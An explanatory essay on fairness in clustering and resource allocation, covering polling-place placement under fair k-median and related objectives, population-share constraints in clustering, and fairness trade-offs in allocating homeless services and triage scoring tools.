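Fair k-median shortened the average trip for all eight groups in both states, including those not in the table. American Indian voters in North Carolina had the smallest percentage reduction, 16% compared with 28% for Asian voters, and the gap between the two groups' average trips grew from 0.74 to 0.77 miles.

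In Florida, Black and Hispanic voters' average distances fell by 31% and 35%, more than white voters' 28%, even though white voters were the group minimax was meant to protect. This suggests that most of the gain came from choosing better sites in general rather than from the fairness objective. An ordinary k-median run on the same data would show whether this is right, but Abbasi and colleagues compared the two methods only on a sample of 4,000 white and 1,000 Black voters from North Carolina.

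Under k-center without a cap, the average trip in Florida rose from 0.87 to 0.92 miles for Black voters, a disadvantaged group, and fell for all seven other groups. This conflict was avoidable, because fair k-median gave every group a shorter average trip than k-center did. But k-center reduced the longest trip to 16 miles, compared with 24 under fair k-median and 35 in 2020, so someone who cares most about the most remote voters could still prefer it. In North Carolina, k-center lengthened the average trip for every group except Asian voters.

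Balanced k-center lengthened the average trip for everyone, and more than doubled it for Black voters in Florida. With the tightest cap, the longest trip in Florida was 50 miles, a poor result for a method designed to keep the longest trip short. Such a result is possible because the method is only guaranteed to stay within 49 times the optimum.

Both versions of fair k-median brought the median school ratio to exactly 1 for every group in both states. Under the 2020 sites, it had been 1.26 for Hispanic voters and 1.24 for Black voters in Florida. But the median is 1 whenever more than half of a group votes at the nearest school, whether the share is 55% or 95%. Abbasi and colleagues report only medians for the new sites, so Black voters in North Carolina, who had the highest mean ratio in 2020, may still have the highest mean under the new sites.

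Some local differences were much larger than the statewide ones. In Glades County, Florida, the gap between the longest and shortest group median trips was 6.26 miles in 2020 and 1.21 miles under fair k-median. The smaller gap is a large improvement in parity, but it doesn't show whether every group in the county benefited.

### Crowding and extra sites

Abbasi and colleagues report load at the new sites only as a ratio to white voters' median load. In North Carolina, fair k-median reduced this ratio from 1.20 to 1.12 for Asian voters but raised it from 1.00 to 1.12 for Black voters. So Black voters' sites became more crowded unless white voters' median load fell by about 11% or more. This is the only case where fair k-median may have made a disadvantaged group worse off, but we can't tell from the published figures whether it did.

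A cap limits the problem, but it requires more sites.

| Cap, as a multiple of the average load | Extra sites, Florida | Extra sites, North Carolina | Black voters' load relative to white voters', North Carolina |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 1,472 | 915 | 1.02 |
| 1.5 | 690 | 432 | 1.05 |
| 1.9 | 276 | 207 | 1.07 |

Judging by the average loads in the paper, the algorithm started with about 3,440 sites in Florida and 1,920 in North Carolina, so meeting the middle cap takes roughly a fifth more sites. In North Carolina, the tightest cap works out to about 3,000 voters per site, which is below the 2020 median load for every group except American Indian voters, who already had the least crowded sites. Under that cap, average trips were still shorter than in 2020 for all eight groups. So with nearly 50% more sites, the state could have avoided the possible loss to Black voters. Abbasi and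 colleagues suggest that officials could instead put more voting booths at the busiest sites.

The cap hurts some individuals. Under the middle setting in North Carolina, the longest trip for an American Indian voter rose from 16 to 19 miles, even though the group's average distance fell.

### How much of the conflict was avoidable

No group's average distance to a polling place had to rise for another's to fall, at least compared with 2020. One reason is that polling places were not scarce. Florida had enough to use about three-quarters of the 4,499 schools and libraries that Abbasi and colleagues could locate. A county with five early-voting sites has much less room to help one group without hurting another.

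The 2020 sites are also an easy baseline to beat, because the algorithms ignore precincts. Real voters have to use their precinct's site even if another is closer, while fair k-median can assign each voter to any site it opens. Some of the improvement may come from removing precinct boundaries, which officials may be unable to do. Bagwe and colleagues offer some evidence that changing buildings alone would help. They found that some precincts could raise turnout considerably by moving the polls to another existing building. *Optimal Consolidation of Polling Locations* describes a model closer to what election officials need. It assigns whole precincts to sites, distributes voting resources among them and requires that most voters wait no longer than a set limit, such as 30 minutes.

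Using straight-line distance is another weakness. If a river or motorway is in the way, a polling place half a mile away can be a three-mile trip, so a group living near such barriers could travel further under a plan that reduces its straight-line distance. Abbasi and colleagues also point out that measuring load and distance leaves out public transport, access for disabled voters and time off work, and that voting by mail would avoid the problems of both load and distance.

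The study doesn't trace the frontier, so it can't show how much shorter American Indian voters' trips could get, or which groups would then have to travel farther. The best-case test, which let any home be a polling place, gives some idea of how much the distances depend on the available buildings. In North Carolina, American Indian voters' average distance fell from 1.65 to 1.31 miles in that test, and no other group's average rose.

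### The Kolm-Pollak measure

Horton, Murrell and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, place polling sites with a measure that falls between k-median and k-center. Researchers on environmental justice already used it to compare how unequally pollution affects people. For N people who travel distances z₁, …, z_N, the Kolm-Pollak measure is

K = (1/a) ln[(1/N) Σ exp(a·zᵢ)], summing over all N people,

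where a is a positive number. K is the distance that, if everyone travelled it, would be exactly as bad as the actual mix of short and long trips. An extra mile on a long trip raises K more than an extra mile on a short one. When a is close to 0, K is close to the mean, as in k-median, and when a is very large, K is close to the longest trip, as in k-center.

Horton and colleagues set a by multiplying Σzᵢ/Σzᵢ² by a number, usually between 0.5 and 2, that represents how much the planner dislikes inequality. If two people travel 0 metres and two travel 200, the mean is 100, but K is 124 when that number is 1 and 143 when it is 2.

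For a fixed a, minimising K is the same as minimising the sum of the exponentials. Assigning a voter to a site adds a fixed amount, exp(a × distance), to that sum, just as it adds the distance itself in k-median. The problem therefore has the same form as k-median and takes about as long to solve, even for a supermarket version in New York City with more than 200 million variables.

Horton and colleagues compared the three objectives on driving distances to polling places in five cities. In one city, k-median gave an average trip of 2.8 km and a longest trip of 22.8 km, while the Kolm-Pollak plan had an average of 3.1 km and a longest trip of 18.2 km. The k-center plan also had a longest trip of 18.2 km, but its average was 10.3 km, because k-center minimizes only the longest trip and ignores how far everyone else travels. This probably explains much of the harm k-center did in Florida and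 North Carolina. In two of the five cities, the Kolm-Pollak plan did not shorten the longest trip compared with k-median.

The method can also include practical constraints. For early voting in Gwinnett County, Georgia, Horton and colleagues kept at least 10 of the 12 existing sites, because moving a site can reduce turnout, and added a penalty for using churches and fire stations. With 20 sites, K was 3.52 km if the plan used none of those buildings, 3.26 km if it used two and 3.20 km if it used eight. In *Geographic Access to Polling*, Skipper (2025) applied the measure to early-voting sites in nearby DeKalb County in the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections.

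The Kolm-Pollak measure weights people by how far they travel, regardless of group. On the road in the previous section, 100 people from group A live at kilometre 0, 20 from group B at kilometre 4 and 10 from group C at kilometre 10. Measured from kilometre 0, Σzᵢ/Σzᵢ² is 180/1,320, so an inequality setting of 1 sets a at about 0.14 and leaves the site at kilometre 0. A setting of 2 sets a at about 0.27 and moves the site only to kilometre 1.4, while minimax places it at kilometre 5. A planner can calculate K separately for each race, but a plan that minimises K for the whole population may still make a small group travel further. In the city where the average rose from 2.8 to 3.1 km, at least one racial group must have had a longer average trip than under k-median. The results don't show which group, because Horton and colleagues don't break the distances down by race.

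## Requiring every cluster to mirror the population

Minimax and the Kolm-Pollak measure both depend on how far people are from their centres. The other main approach to fair clustering requires each group's share of every cluster to be close to its share of the population.

Mirroring the population matters when clusters receive different treatment. Suppose an advertiser sorts people into segments and shows well-paid jobs to one and badly paid jobs to another. A group with no members in the first segment never sees the better jobs, however close its members are to their cluster's centre. If every segment has the same mix of people, each group gets a proportionate share of whatever the segments receive.

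For a cluster C, write |C| for its number of members and |Cₕ| for the number who belong to group h. The share constraint is

βₕ|C| ≤ |Cₕ| ≤ αₕ|C| for every cluster C and every group h,

where the planner chooses the bounds βₕ and αₕ. A group with 20% of the population might need to make up between 16% and 25% of each cluster. The lower bound prevents exclusion, and the upper bound prevents one group from dominating.

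### Fairlets

*Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) introduced this requirement for two groups, red and blue. It drew on disparate impact, an American legal doctrine under which decisions should not affect protected groups disproportionately, even if nobody used group membership to make them. The paper defines a cluster's balance as the smaller of its red-to-blue and blue-to-red ratios, which ranges from 0 when the cluster has only one colour to 1 when it has equal numbers of both.

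When the population has as many red people as blue, their algorithm for k-center works as follows:

1. Pair each red person with a blue person so that the longest distance within any pair is as short as possible.
2. Choose one member of each pair to represent it.
3. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the representatives.
4. Put everyone in the same cluster as their representative.

The pairs are called fairlets. Each cluster consists of whole pairs, so it is half red and half blue. The longest distance is at most 3 times the optimum (the lowest possible under the constraint), because the pairing adds at most the optimum and the clustering adds at most twice the optimum.

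For looser requirements, such as at least one blue person for every three red and vice versa (t = 3), a fairlet has one person of one colour and up to t of the other. The guarantee is then 4 for k-center and about t + 2.73 for k-median. Finding the best fairlets is NP-hard when t is 3 or more.

Chierichetti and colleagues tested the method on samples of 600 to 1,000 diabetes patients, bank customers and census records. In four of the six tests, ordinary clustering produced at least one single-colour cluster when the number of clusters was large. The fairlet method kept every cluster's balance at 0.5 or more, but its clusters were less compact.

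The choice in step 2 is arbitrary, and the guarantee holds either way. But if the representatives are always red, the algorithm places centres to suit red people and assigns their blue partners to the same centres. Blue people will then tend to be farther from their centres.

### People who belong to several groups

Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, extended the constraint to any number of groups, each with its own bounds, and allowed groups to overlap. An older Black woman, for example, counts towards the shares of three groups. Their algorithm has two steps:

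1. Run any ordinary clustering algorithm and keep its centres.
2. Reassign people to those centres at the lowest total cost that satisfies the share bounds.

It may seem surprising that centres chosen without regard to groups are good enough. To see why, take the best clustering that satisfies the bounds, and move each of its clusters as a whole to the nearest of the ordinary centres. Some clusters may merge, but if a group has between 16% and 25% of each of two clusters, it also has between 16% and 25% of the two combined. The triangle inequality then shows that nobody's new distance is more than twice their distance in the best fair clustering plus their distance in the ordinary one. If the ordinary algorithm has a guarantee of ρ, the result therefore costs at most ρ + 2 times the best fair clustering. (For k-means, this applies to the square root of the total squared distance.)

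Step 2 is a linear program that may split a person between centres, and rounding the solution so that each person has one centre can break the bounds slightly. If each person belongs to at most Δ groups, a group's count in any cluster misses its bound by at most 4Δ + 3 people. This limit is 7 when each person belongs to one group, although a different rounding method reduces it to 3. The limit is 11 when people are grouped by both sex and race, and 15 with a third attribute.

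An error of 11 people hardly matters in a cluster of 10,000, but the guarantee protects the smallest groups least. In a cluster of 200, a lower bound of 5% requires only 10 people, so the guarantee would allow the group to be missing altogether.

Bounds on women and on Black people do not ensure that any cluster contains Black women. A planner can add Black women as an intersectional group with its own bounds, but each Black woman then belongs to three groups, which raises the possible error for every group from 11 to 15.

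In practice, the errors were much smaller. Bera and colleagues set bounds like those in the 16%-to-25% example and recorded the largest violation, counted in people, across runs with 2 to 10 clusters.

| Dataset | Ordinary k-means | Bera and colleagues' algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portuguese bank customers | 22.0 | 1.5 |
| American census records | 773.2 | 1.1 |
| Credit-card clients | 192.0 | 2.3 |

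The k-means cost rose by at most 15%.

Bera and colleagues also tried enforcing the bounds for one attribute at a time. On the census records, with four clusters, bounds on race alone also gave fair shares by sex, but bounds on sex alone left large imbalances by race. Enforcing both usually made the clusters only slightly less compact than enforcing one. The test had no uncorrected clustering for comparison, so it doesn't show whether balancing the sexes worsened the racial imbalance or left it in place.

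### Whose members travel

Some people have to go to a centre that is not their nearest so that every cluster has the required share of each group. The constraint does not determine which group these people come from.

In the clustering section's road example, groups A, B and C are at kilometres 0, 4 and 10, so with three sites nobody needs to travel. But if every site must serve the groups in the population ratio of 10:2:1, group A is a majority at every site, and k-median puts all three sites at kilometre 0. B then travels 4 km and C travels 10 km, as they would with a single site. Loosening the bounds to 80% of each group's share doesn't help, because A is still a majority at every site.

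Placing all three sites at kilometre 10 would satisfy the constraint equally well, and A would then travel 10 km, B 6 km and C nothing. Among the placements that satisfy the constraint, minimising total distance favours the largest group.

Sometimes total distance does not settle it either. *Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four tight trios of people and four blue people close together in the middle. People in different places are at least a distance R apart, and each cluster must be half red and half blue. Suppose each trio has two red people and one blue, all distances between places are exactly R, and up to five centres are allowed. The population is then eight red and eight blue people, but each trio has one more red person than blue, and the middle has four more blue people than red.

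| Who moves | Red people's average distance | Blue people's average distance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One red person from each trio goes to the middle | R/2 | 0 | 4R |
| Each blue person in the middle goes to a different trio | 0 | R/2 | 4R |
| Two red people go to the middle, and two blue people go to trios | R/4 | R/4 | 4R |

The first two rows correspond to the paper's two solutions. Both have the same total cost, so if an algorithm only minimises that cost, a detail such as the order of the data could decide which group bears the whole burden. The third row, added to the paper's example, shows that the groups can sometimes share the burden without raising the total cost, provided someone specifies that they should.

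If every cluster must mirror the population, the conflict is unavoidable, because no row makes one group better off without making the other worse off. Without that constraint, five centres would leave everyone with almost no distance to travel. Whether the loss is avoidable therefore depends on whether being in a mixed cluster is itself part of how well a group fares. It may well be for schools, but it probably isn't for a clinic that treats everyone alike.

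Dickerson and colleagues note that researchers usually report how much the constraint raises the total clustering cost, and almost never how much it raises the cost for each group. The 15% increase that Bera and colleagues found is in the total cost, and most of it could have fallen on one race.

Being far from a centre can also harm people after the clustering is finished, because analysts often flag distant records as anomalies, such as possible fraud. In another of the paper's examples, ordinary clustering leaves everyone very close to a centre, but the share constraint assigns some blue people to a distant one. An analyst who then looked for outliers would flag only blue people.

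### When every group loses

Dickerson and colleagues also prove that both the share constraint and minimax can leave every group worse off than necessary. Their proof needs a measure of how well off people are. They give each person a utility of

(3r − distance to the centre) + 3r × (balance of the cluster),

where r is a fixed distance and balance is the ratio that Chierichetti and colleagues defined. A person in a perfectly mixed cluster gains 3r compared with a person in a single-colour cluster, which makes up for 3r of extra distance.

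The example has four centres and two regions very far apart, with equal numbers of red and blue people in each region. Creating mixed clusters means sending people a distance of 7r in region 1, but no more than 2r in region 2.

| Rule | Utility in region 1 | Utility in region 2 | Average for each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares in every cluster | at most −r | at most 5r | at most 2r |
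| Minimax distance | at most 2r | at most 2r | at most 2r |
| Maximise the worse-off group's average utility | 2r | at least 4r | at least 3r |

The share constraint forces mixing in region 1, where it does more harm than good. Minimax keeps the colours apart in region 2, where mixing would do little harm. The welfare-based rule mixes people only in region 2, and both groups gain at least r on average. By this measure, the other two rules choose solutions off the frontier, and the losses are avoidable.

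The result depends on how much people value mixing. If a perfectly mixed cluster were worth m × r instead of 3r, the solution that mixes only region 2 would give an average of at least (3 + m)r/2. The share constraint would give at most (m − 1)r, and minimax would still give at most 2r. The mixed solution is therefore sure to beat both when m is between 1 and 5. Minimax may be better if m is below 1, and the share constraint may be better if m is above 5.

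The right value of m is hard to know in a real case, and groups may disagree about it. Parents from one minority might accept a long bus ride for a mixed school, while parents from another might prefer a nearby school where their children are in the majority. Dickerson and colleagues' general model lets each person have different preferences, but the formula used for the proof does not.

Zhang and colleagues use welfare objectives that combine distance with departures from population shares. They weight each departure by cluster size, so even a large departure in a tiny cluster has little effect. They also let the planner count only under-representation, whereas the ordinary share constraint treats a group as badly served when it has too many members in a cluster, even if that cluster receives the best jobs.

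### Capping the cost first

The share constraint can raise the total cost by any amount. If all the red people live in one town and all the blue people in another, moving the towns farther apart raises the cost of mixed clusters but not of clusters within one town. *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost* (Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues, 2021) therefore reverses the problem. The planner sets a limit U on the total cost, and the algorithm gets as close to the required shares as it can within that limit. One motive is that American law lets an organisation defend unequal outcomes by showing a business necessity.

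Each group h gets a violation Δₕ, the smallest number for which

(βₕ − Δₕ)|C| ≤ |Cₕ| ≤ (αₕ + Δₕ)|C| holds in every cluster C.

It measures how far the group's share is outside its bounds in the cluster where it is worst. (This Δₕ is unrelated to the Δ that counts how many groups a person belongs to.) With several groups, the planner has to decide how to weigh one group's violation against another's. Suppose three clusterings all meet the cost limit and have these violations, in percentage points:

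| Clustering | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| R | 6 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

Minimising the sum of the violations selects P, where C bears the entire violation. Minimising the largest violation rules out P but ties Q and R, even though R is better for B and no worse for anyone else. Leximin minimises the largest violation, then the second-largest, then the third, so it selects R.

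All three rules have a weakness when groups differ greatly in size. If a group makes up 1% of the population and has no members in a cluster, its violation there is at most 1 percentage point. A group that makes up half the population has a violation of 5 points if its share falls 5 points below its lower bound. Minimising the maximum violation would prioritise the second group, even though the first has no members in its cluster.

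The algorithm first finds centres with an ordinary method. It then tries possible values for the violations and uses a linear program to check whether any assignment achieves them within the cost limit. Esmaeili and colleagues tried values in steps of 1/128. To minimise the largest violation, the algorithm uses the same value for every group, so about seven checks are enough for any number of groups. To minimise the sum of violations, it has to consider combinations of values, and five groups could require on the order of 128⁴ checks, about 270 million. Their tests of the sum used only two groups.

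Those tests used American census records from two datasets, with men and women as the groups. As the limit on the k-means cost rose, the sum of the violations fell below 0.1 and came close to zero. For the same limit, the sum was lower with fewer clusters.

The leximin tests on race divided 32,561 people from five groups into 10 clusters, and those on age divided 20,000 people from three groups into 5 clusters. The bounds allowed each group's share of a cluster to differ from its population share by 5% of that share for race and 10% for age. Some groups' violations fell only when the planner allowed a higher total cost than other groups needed. A cost limit high enough for one racial group can therefore leave another's shares well outside its bounds. The smallest cluster in any of these tests on the full samples had 159 people, so rounding to whole people could shift a group's share by at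 most a little over 1 percentage point. That shift could still remove the entire share of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

A small example in the paper shows how raising the limit on travel distance allows more mixing. Five red people and then five blue people stand in a line, each a distance r from the next, and there are two centres. If nobody may travel more than 2r, each cluster contains only one colour. If the limit is 3r, each cluster can have three people of one colour and two of the other, which reduces both groups' violation of a half-and-half requirement from 50 to 10 percentage points. With the centres at the fourth and seventh people, the average distance rises from 1.2r to 2.2r for both colours. In other cases, raising the limit has no effect until it reaches the distance between two towns, when perfect mixing becomes possible.

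The cost limit applies to the whole population, so it does not protect any particular group from long distances. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection and note that the method can leave one group with lower utility than another for no good reason.

### Rules that exclude each other

A planner might hope to satisfy both kinds of rule, with mixed clusters and a fair distribution of distances. A year before their critique, the same four researchers showed that this is sometimes impossible. Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering*, consider three rules based on distance:

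- minimax, or any solution within a fixed multiple of the minimax optimum;
- neighbourhood fairness, under which everyone has a centre within a fixed multiple of the distance that takes in their nearest n/k people;
- proportional fairness, under which no set of at least n/k people could all do better with a centre of their own, again up to a fixed multiple.

The proof for the first two needs only two centres and two villages, one with 100 red people and one with 100 blue. Putting a centre in each village reduces every distance to zero. Half-and-half clusters require some people to leave their village, and any positive distance is infinitely worse than zero. The conflict remains even if a cluster of 100 needs only one person of the other colour. The proof for proportional fairness uses at least five centres. The required shares force at least n/k people of one colour to use centres on the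 other colour's side of the map, and those people could all do better with a centre near home.

These are worst cases, and the first proof relies on the optimum being exactly zero. If people in each village lived a few hundred metres apart, a mixed clustering's ratio to the minimax optimum would be finite, though perhaps very large. Real towns are also rarely as segregated as the villages in the proof.

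The paper also considers requiring each group to supply some of the centres, which may be desirable when the centres are members of a panel or examples that summarise a dataset. This requirement can create a conflict among three groups. Suppose two villages each have 100 blue people, a third has 50 red and 50 green, and there are three centres. Placing one centre in each village puts everyone at zero distance from a centre, but the third village's centre is either red or green, so one of those groups has no representative. If every group must have one, the third village gets two centres and one blue village gets none, so its 100 people must rely on a centre in another village.

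The green group gains a representative and the blue group loses one, while nobody's distance gets shorter. With only three centres, the green and red groups cannot both be represented unless the blue group loses a representative, but a fourth centre would avoid this loss.

Dickerson and colleagues show that when clusters must already be mixed, also requiring representative centres at most doubles the longest distance from a person to their cluster's centre, if each group's count may be off by two people per cluster. When centres must already be representative, also requiring mixed clusters can increase that distance without limit.

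Hennes and Hillebrand (2026), in *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means*, improved the k-center guarantee for satisfying both requirements from 8 to 4 times the optimum, again with counts off by at most two. They also gave the first fast algorithms with constant guarantees for k-median (about 10.1) and k-means (about 325). None of these factors grows with the number of groups, provided that groups do not overlap. But each guarantee is relative to the best clustering that satisfies both requirements. In the three-village example, if the planner required only representative centres, a solution that leaves 100 blue people without a centre would count as optimal, and the guarantee would not reflect their loss.

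### Repairing an existing clustering

Organisations often already have a clustering, such as a set of school catchments, and want to change it as little as possible. *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) requires each repaired cluster to match the population's group shares exactly. It measures change by counting the pairs of people whom the repair separates or brings together.

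With two groups of equal size, a fast algorithm finds the smallest possible change. With three or more groups, the problem is NP-hard, even if all the groups are the same size. Chakraborty and colleagues' approximation algorithm balances the groups in pairs, then balances those pairs against each other, and so on. Each doubling of the number of groups triples the approximation factor, so the guarantee is nine times weaker for eight groups than for two.

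Their measure counts every pair equally, so separating 100 pairs of classmates from one small minority counts the same as separating 100 pairs drawn from the whole school. The smallest possible repair can therefore break up one disadvantaged group's ties far more than another's.

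## Dividing scarce services among homeless households

A flat can house only one household at a time, whereas a polling place can serve everyone who lives nearby. Some households also benefit from a flat far more than others.

Mashiat and colleagues examined this problem with records of homeless services in an American metropolitan area from 2007 to 2014. Their data cover 3,375 households that received one of three services:

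- transitional housing, which offers accommodation for up to 24 months and a case manager to help with problems such as addiction;
- rapid rehousing, which offers a rented home for six months without intensive case management;
- emergency shelter, which offers a bed for a month or two at most.

Caseworkers assigned households to these services day by day and reserved transitional housing for those with greater needs.

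### Estimating what each service would do

The records show whether a household asked for help again after the service it received, but not what would have happened with another service. Mashiat and colleagues filled this gap with predictions from an earlier study, in which Amanda Kube, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler trained a model called BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The model estimates each household's probability of returning to the homeless system within two years under each service. The household's outcome is 1 minus this probability, so a 30% chance of returning gives an outcome of 0.7. A household that moves away or gives up asking for help also counts as a success.

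The table gives the share of each group for which each service has the best predicted outcome.

| Group | Transitional housing | Rapid rehousing | Emergency shelter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All households | 68% | 27% | 5% |
| Single women with children | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Single women without children | 70% | 30% | 1% |
| Black women | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| White women | 34% | 62% | 4% |
| Black men | 95% | 2% | 3% |
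| White men | 80% | 14% | 6% |

Differences in which service works best for each group can reduce conflict between them. Suppose a single mother is in transitional housing, a woman without children is in rapid rehousing, and each would do better with the other's service. Swapping their places would help both without hurting anyone else. Conflict is harder to avoid between groups that need the same service, such as Black men and single women without children, most of whom do best in transitional housing.

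### Improvement and shortfall

There are two natural ways to measure how well a household has done. Its improvement is its outcome minus the outcome it would have had with the service that is worst for it. Its shortfall is the outcome it would have had with the service that is best for it minus its actual outcome. (Mashiat and colleagues call this regret, and use "shortfall" for a version based on ratios.) A policy could aim to equalize either average improvement or average shortfall across groups, and either goal could be described as making services equally effective for everyone.

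Mashiat and colleagues prove that the two aims usually conflict. Write u for a household's outcome, and u_min and u_max for its outcomes with its worst and best services. Then

(u − u_min) + (u_max − u) = u_max − u_min.

When improvement and shortfall are added, the outcome u cancels, leaving the household's range, which is the most that the choice of service can change its outcome. The same holds for group averages, so if one group has a larger average range than another, no policy can give the two groups both equal average improvement and equal average shortfall.

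In these data, the average range was 0.07 for households without children and 0.04 for households with children. The caseworkers' assignments favoured households without children by 1.3 percentage points when measured by improvement, and households with children by 1.6 points when measured by shortfall. These two figures add up to 2.9, which matches the 3-point difference in range apart from rounding. Which group the caseworkers favoured depends on the measure because households with children had less to gain from a good assignment and less to lose from a bad one.

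Similarly, Black men were 2 points ahead of white men on improvement but 0.9 points behind on shortfall. People under 25 with and without a disability improved equally, so their shortfalls had to differ.

Contradictory verdicts of this kind are possible whenever the two groups' ranges differ and neither group improves more under every policy. Suppose one policy gives the first group the larger improvement and another gives the second group the larger improvement. A planner could apply one policy to a random part of the population, with a proportionate share of the places, and the other to everyone else. Adjusting the split can bring the difference in improvement to any value between those the two policies produce, including a very small advantage for the group with the larger range. That group must then also have the larger shortfall, which accounts for most of the difference in range.

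Using ratios instead of differences can also change which group appears favoured. If one group's success rate rises from 20% to 30% and another's from 60% to 75%, the second group gains more percentage points (15 versus 10), but the first gains more relative to its starting rate (50% versus 25%). In a simulation with two groups and three services, Mashiat and colleagues found that switching to ratios reversed which group a random assignment favoured.

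In another simulation, the two groups had the same average outcome under each service, but outcomes varied more within one group. A policy that maximised the total outcome gave 65% of the more varied group their best service, compared with 46% of the other group. Maximising the total means giving priority to the people with the most to gain, and a more varied group has more of them.

### Thirty places and three groups

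A hypothetical city has 30 places in a housing programme and three disadvantaged groups of 30 households each.

| Group | Chance of staying housed without a place | Chance with a place | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With no places, an average of 42 households would stay housed. The next table compares five rules for dividing the places. Some figures are fractions because they are averages.

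| Rule | Places for A, B and C | A's households housed | B's households housed | C's households housed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most households housed | 0, 30, 0 | 18 | 21 | 15 | 54 |
| Minimax | 0, 18, 12 | 18 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 50.4 |
| Equal places | 10, 10, 10 | 20 | 13 | 16 | 49 |
| Equal improvement | 8.6, 4.3, 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.7 | 16.7 | 47.1 |
| Smallest largest shortfall | 10, 20, 0 | 20 | 17 | 15 | 52 |

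Giving every place to B houses the most households, because each place increases the number housed by more in B than in any other group. B then goes from the worst-off group to the best-off, and C becomes the worst-off. Minimax moves 12 places from B to C, which results in 4.8 fewer households housed in B and only 1.2 more in C.

The last two rules treat C in opposite ways. Equal improvement gives C more than half the places because each place helps C's households least, so C needs the most places to gain as much as the others. The shortfall rule compares each group with how it would do if all its households had places. With no places, C would be 3 households short, A 6 and B 12. The rule reduces the shortfalls of A and B to 4 each and gives C nothing. Exactly equal shortfalls are impossible because bringing A and B down to C's level of 3 would take 37.5 places.

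All five divisions are on the frontier, since every place is in use and every place helps the group that has it. B's loss under minimax is therefore unavoidable if C is to gain. But the example assumes that all households in a group gain equally from a place. Suppose instead that ten of A's households would each gain 0.5 and the other twenty only 0.05, which gives the same average of 0.2. If A allocated ten places by lottery, two more of its households would stay housed on average. If it gave them to the ten households with the most to gain, the average increase would be five instead of two, and outcomes for B and C would not change.

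### Equal places and equal outcomes

In 2018 a committee of the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) found that Black clients received permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with support services, at least as often as other racial groups. But they returned to homelessness much more often. Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, explain why equal shares of housing and equal outcomes rarely go together. If a share p of each group receives a place, two groups g and h end up with equal outcomes only if

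p × (h's average gain − g's average gain) = g's rate without places − h's rate without places.

For B and C in the example, p × 0.3 = 0.2, so two-thirds of each group would need a place, and 57% of each would then stay housed. No value of p works for A and C, because A starts ahead and also gains more from a place. With three groups, the same value of p has to work for every pair.

Ranking people by vulnerability can leave gaps in outcomes between groups even if the score predicts risk equally well for every group, because the score measures what will happen to people without help, not how much help would change it. Jo and colleagues show that a rule that also uses predicted benefit can narrow these gaps, but it may no longer put the most vulnerable people first.

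They also point out that a rule that ignores group membership can narrow the gap between two groups while widening the gap between one of them and a third. For example, priority for people with disabilities helps each group in proportion to its number of disabled members, so a planner cannot use it to adjust one group's outcome alone.

A rule that uses group membership can make all groups' outcomes equal if there are enough places and each group's average gain is at least as large as its gap with the best-off group. In the example, this would take 52.5 places, with 22.5 for B, 30 for C and none for A, and 18 households in each group would then be housed. But Jo and colleagues note that discrimination rules usually prohibit using group membership this way.

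### Triage tools and the groups they miss

Communities across North America assess how vulnerable homeless households are and give priority to the neediest, as *Street-Level AI* (2025) describes. Many have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which is scored from 0 to 17. Its developers recommended permanent supportive housing for people who scored 8 or more and rapid rehousing for those who scored 4 to 7.

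The USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) compared 71,747 of these assessments in Los Angeles with what happened to people over the next two years. It counted people as vulnerable if they had an adverse event such as a hospital stay, a jail booking or death. Given one person who had such an event and one who did not, the VI-SPDAT ranked the first as more vulnerable about 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The tool missed 54% of vulnerable white people. This rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for Black people and 3.2 points higher for Latino people, and the largest gap for any group was 8.5 points.

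The researchers then built a shorter tool with 19 questions. It raised accuracy from the old questionnaire's 54% to 60% and reduced every gap to less than 1 point, narrowing the gap for several disadvantaged groups at once. A version designed only for accuracy reached 64% but still favoured white people. The fairer tool is therefore less accurate than it could be, and vulnerable people of any race might lose their place in the queue as a result.

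Even a perfectly fair score does not increase the supply of housing, so if Black and Latino people move up the queue, others must move down. Some of them will be white people with disabilities or women fleeing violence. The USC Center for AI in Society also warns that groups may have different average scores even when the tool is unbiased, so a single cut-off can still give them unequal shares of housing.

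Los Angeles officials have since stopped strictly ranking people by score, according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024), and anyone who scored at least 8 could receive priority depending on other factors. *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, a notice for sessions in April 2026, describes a 19-item tool that replaces the VI-SPDAT for adults.

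Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, replaced the VI-SPDAT with a model that predicts risk. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) found that Black and white clients then saw parallel increases, so the racial disparity did not shrink. It found no evidence of a racial disparity in who received services among people assessed with the main model alone, but a significant one among those assessed with an alternative survey. A county can therefore treat groups unequally even with a fair main tool if it assesses some people differently.

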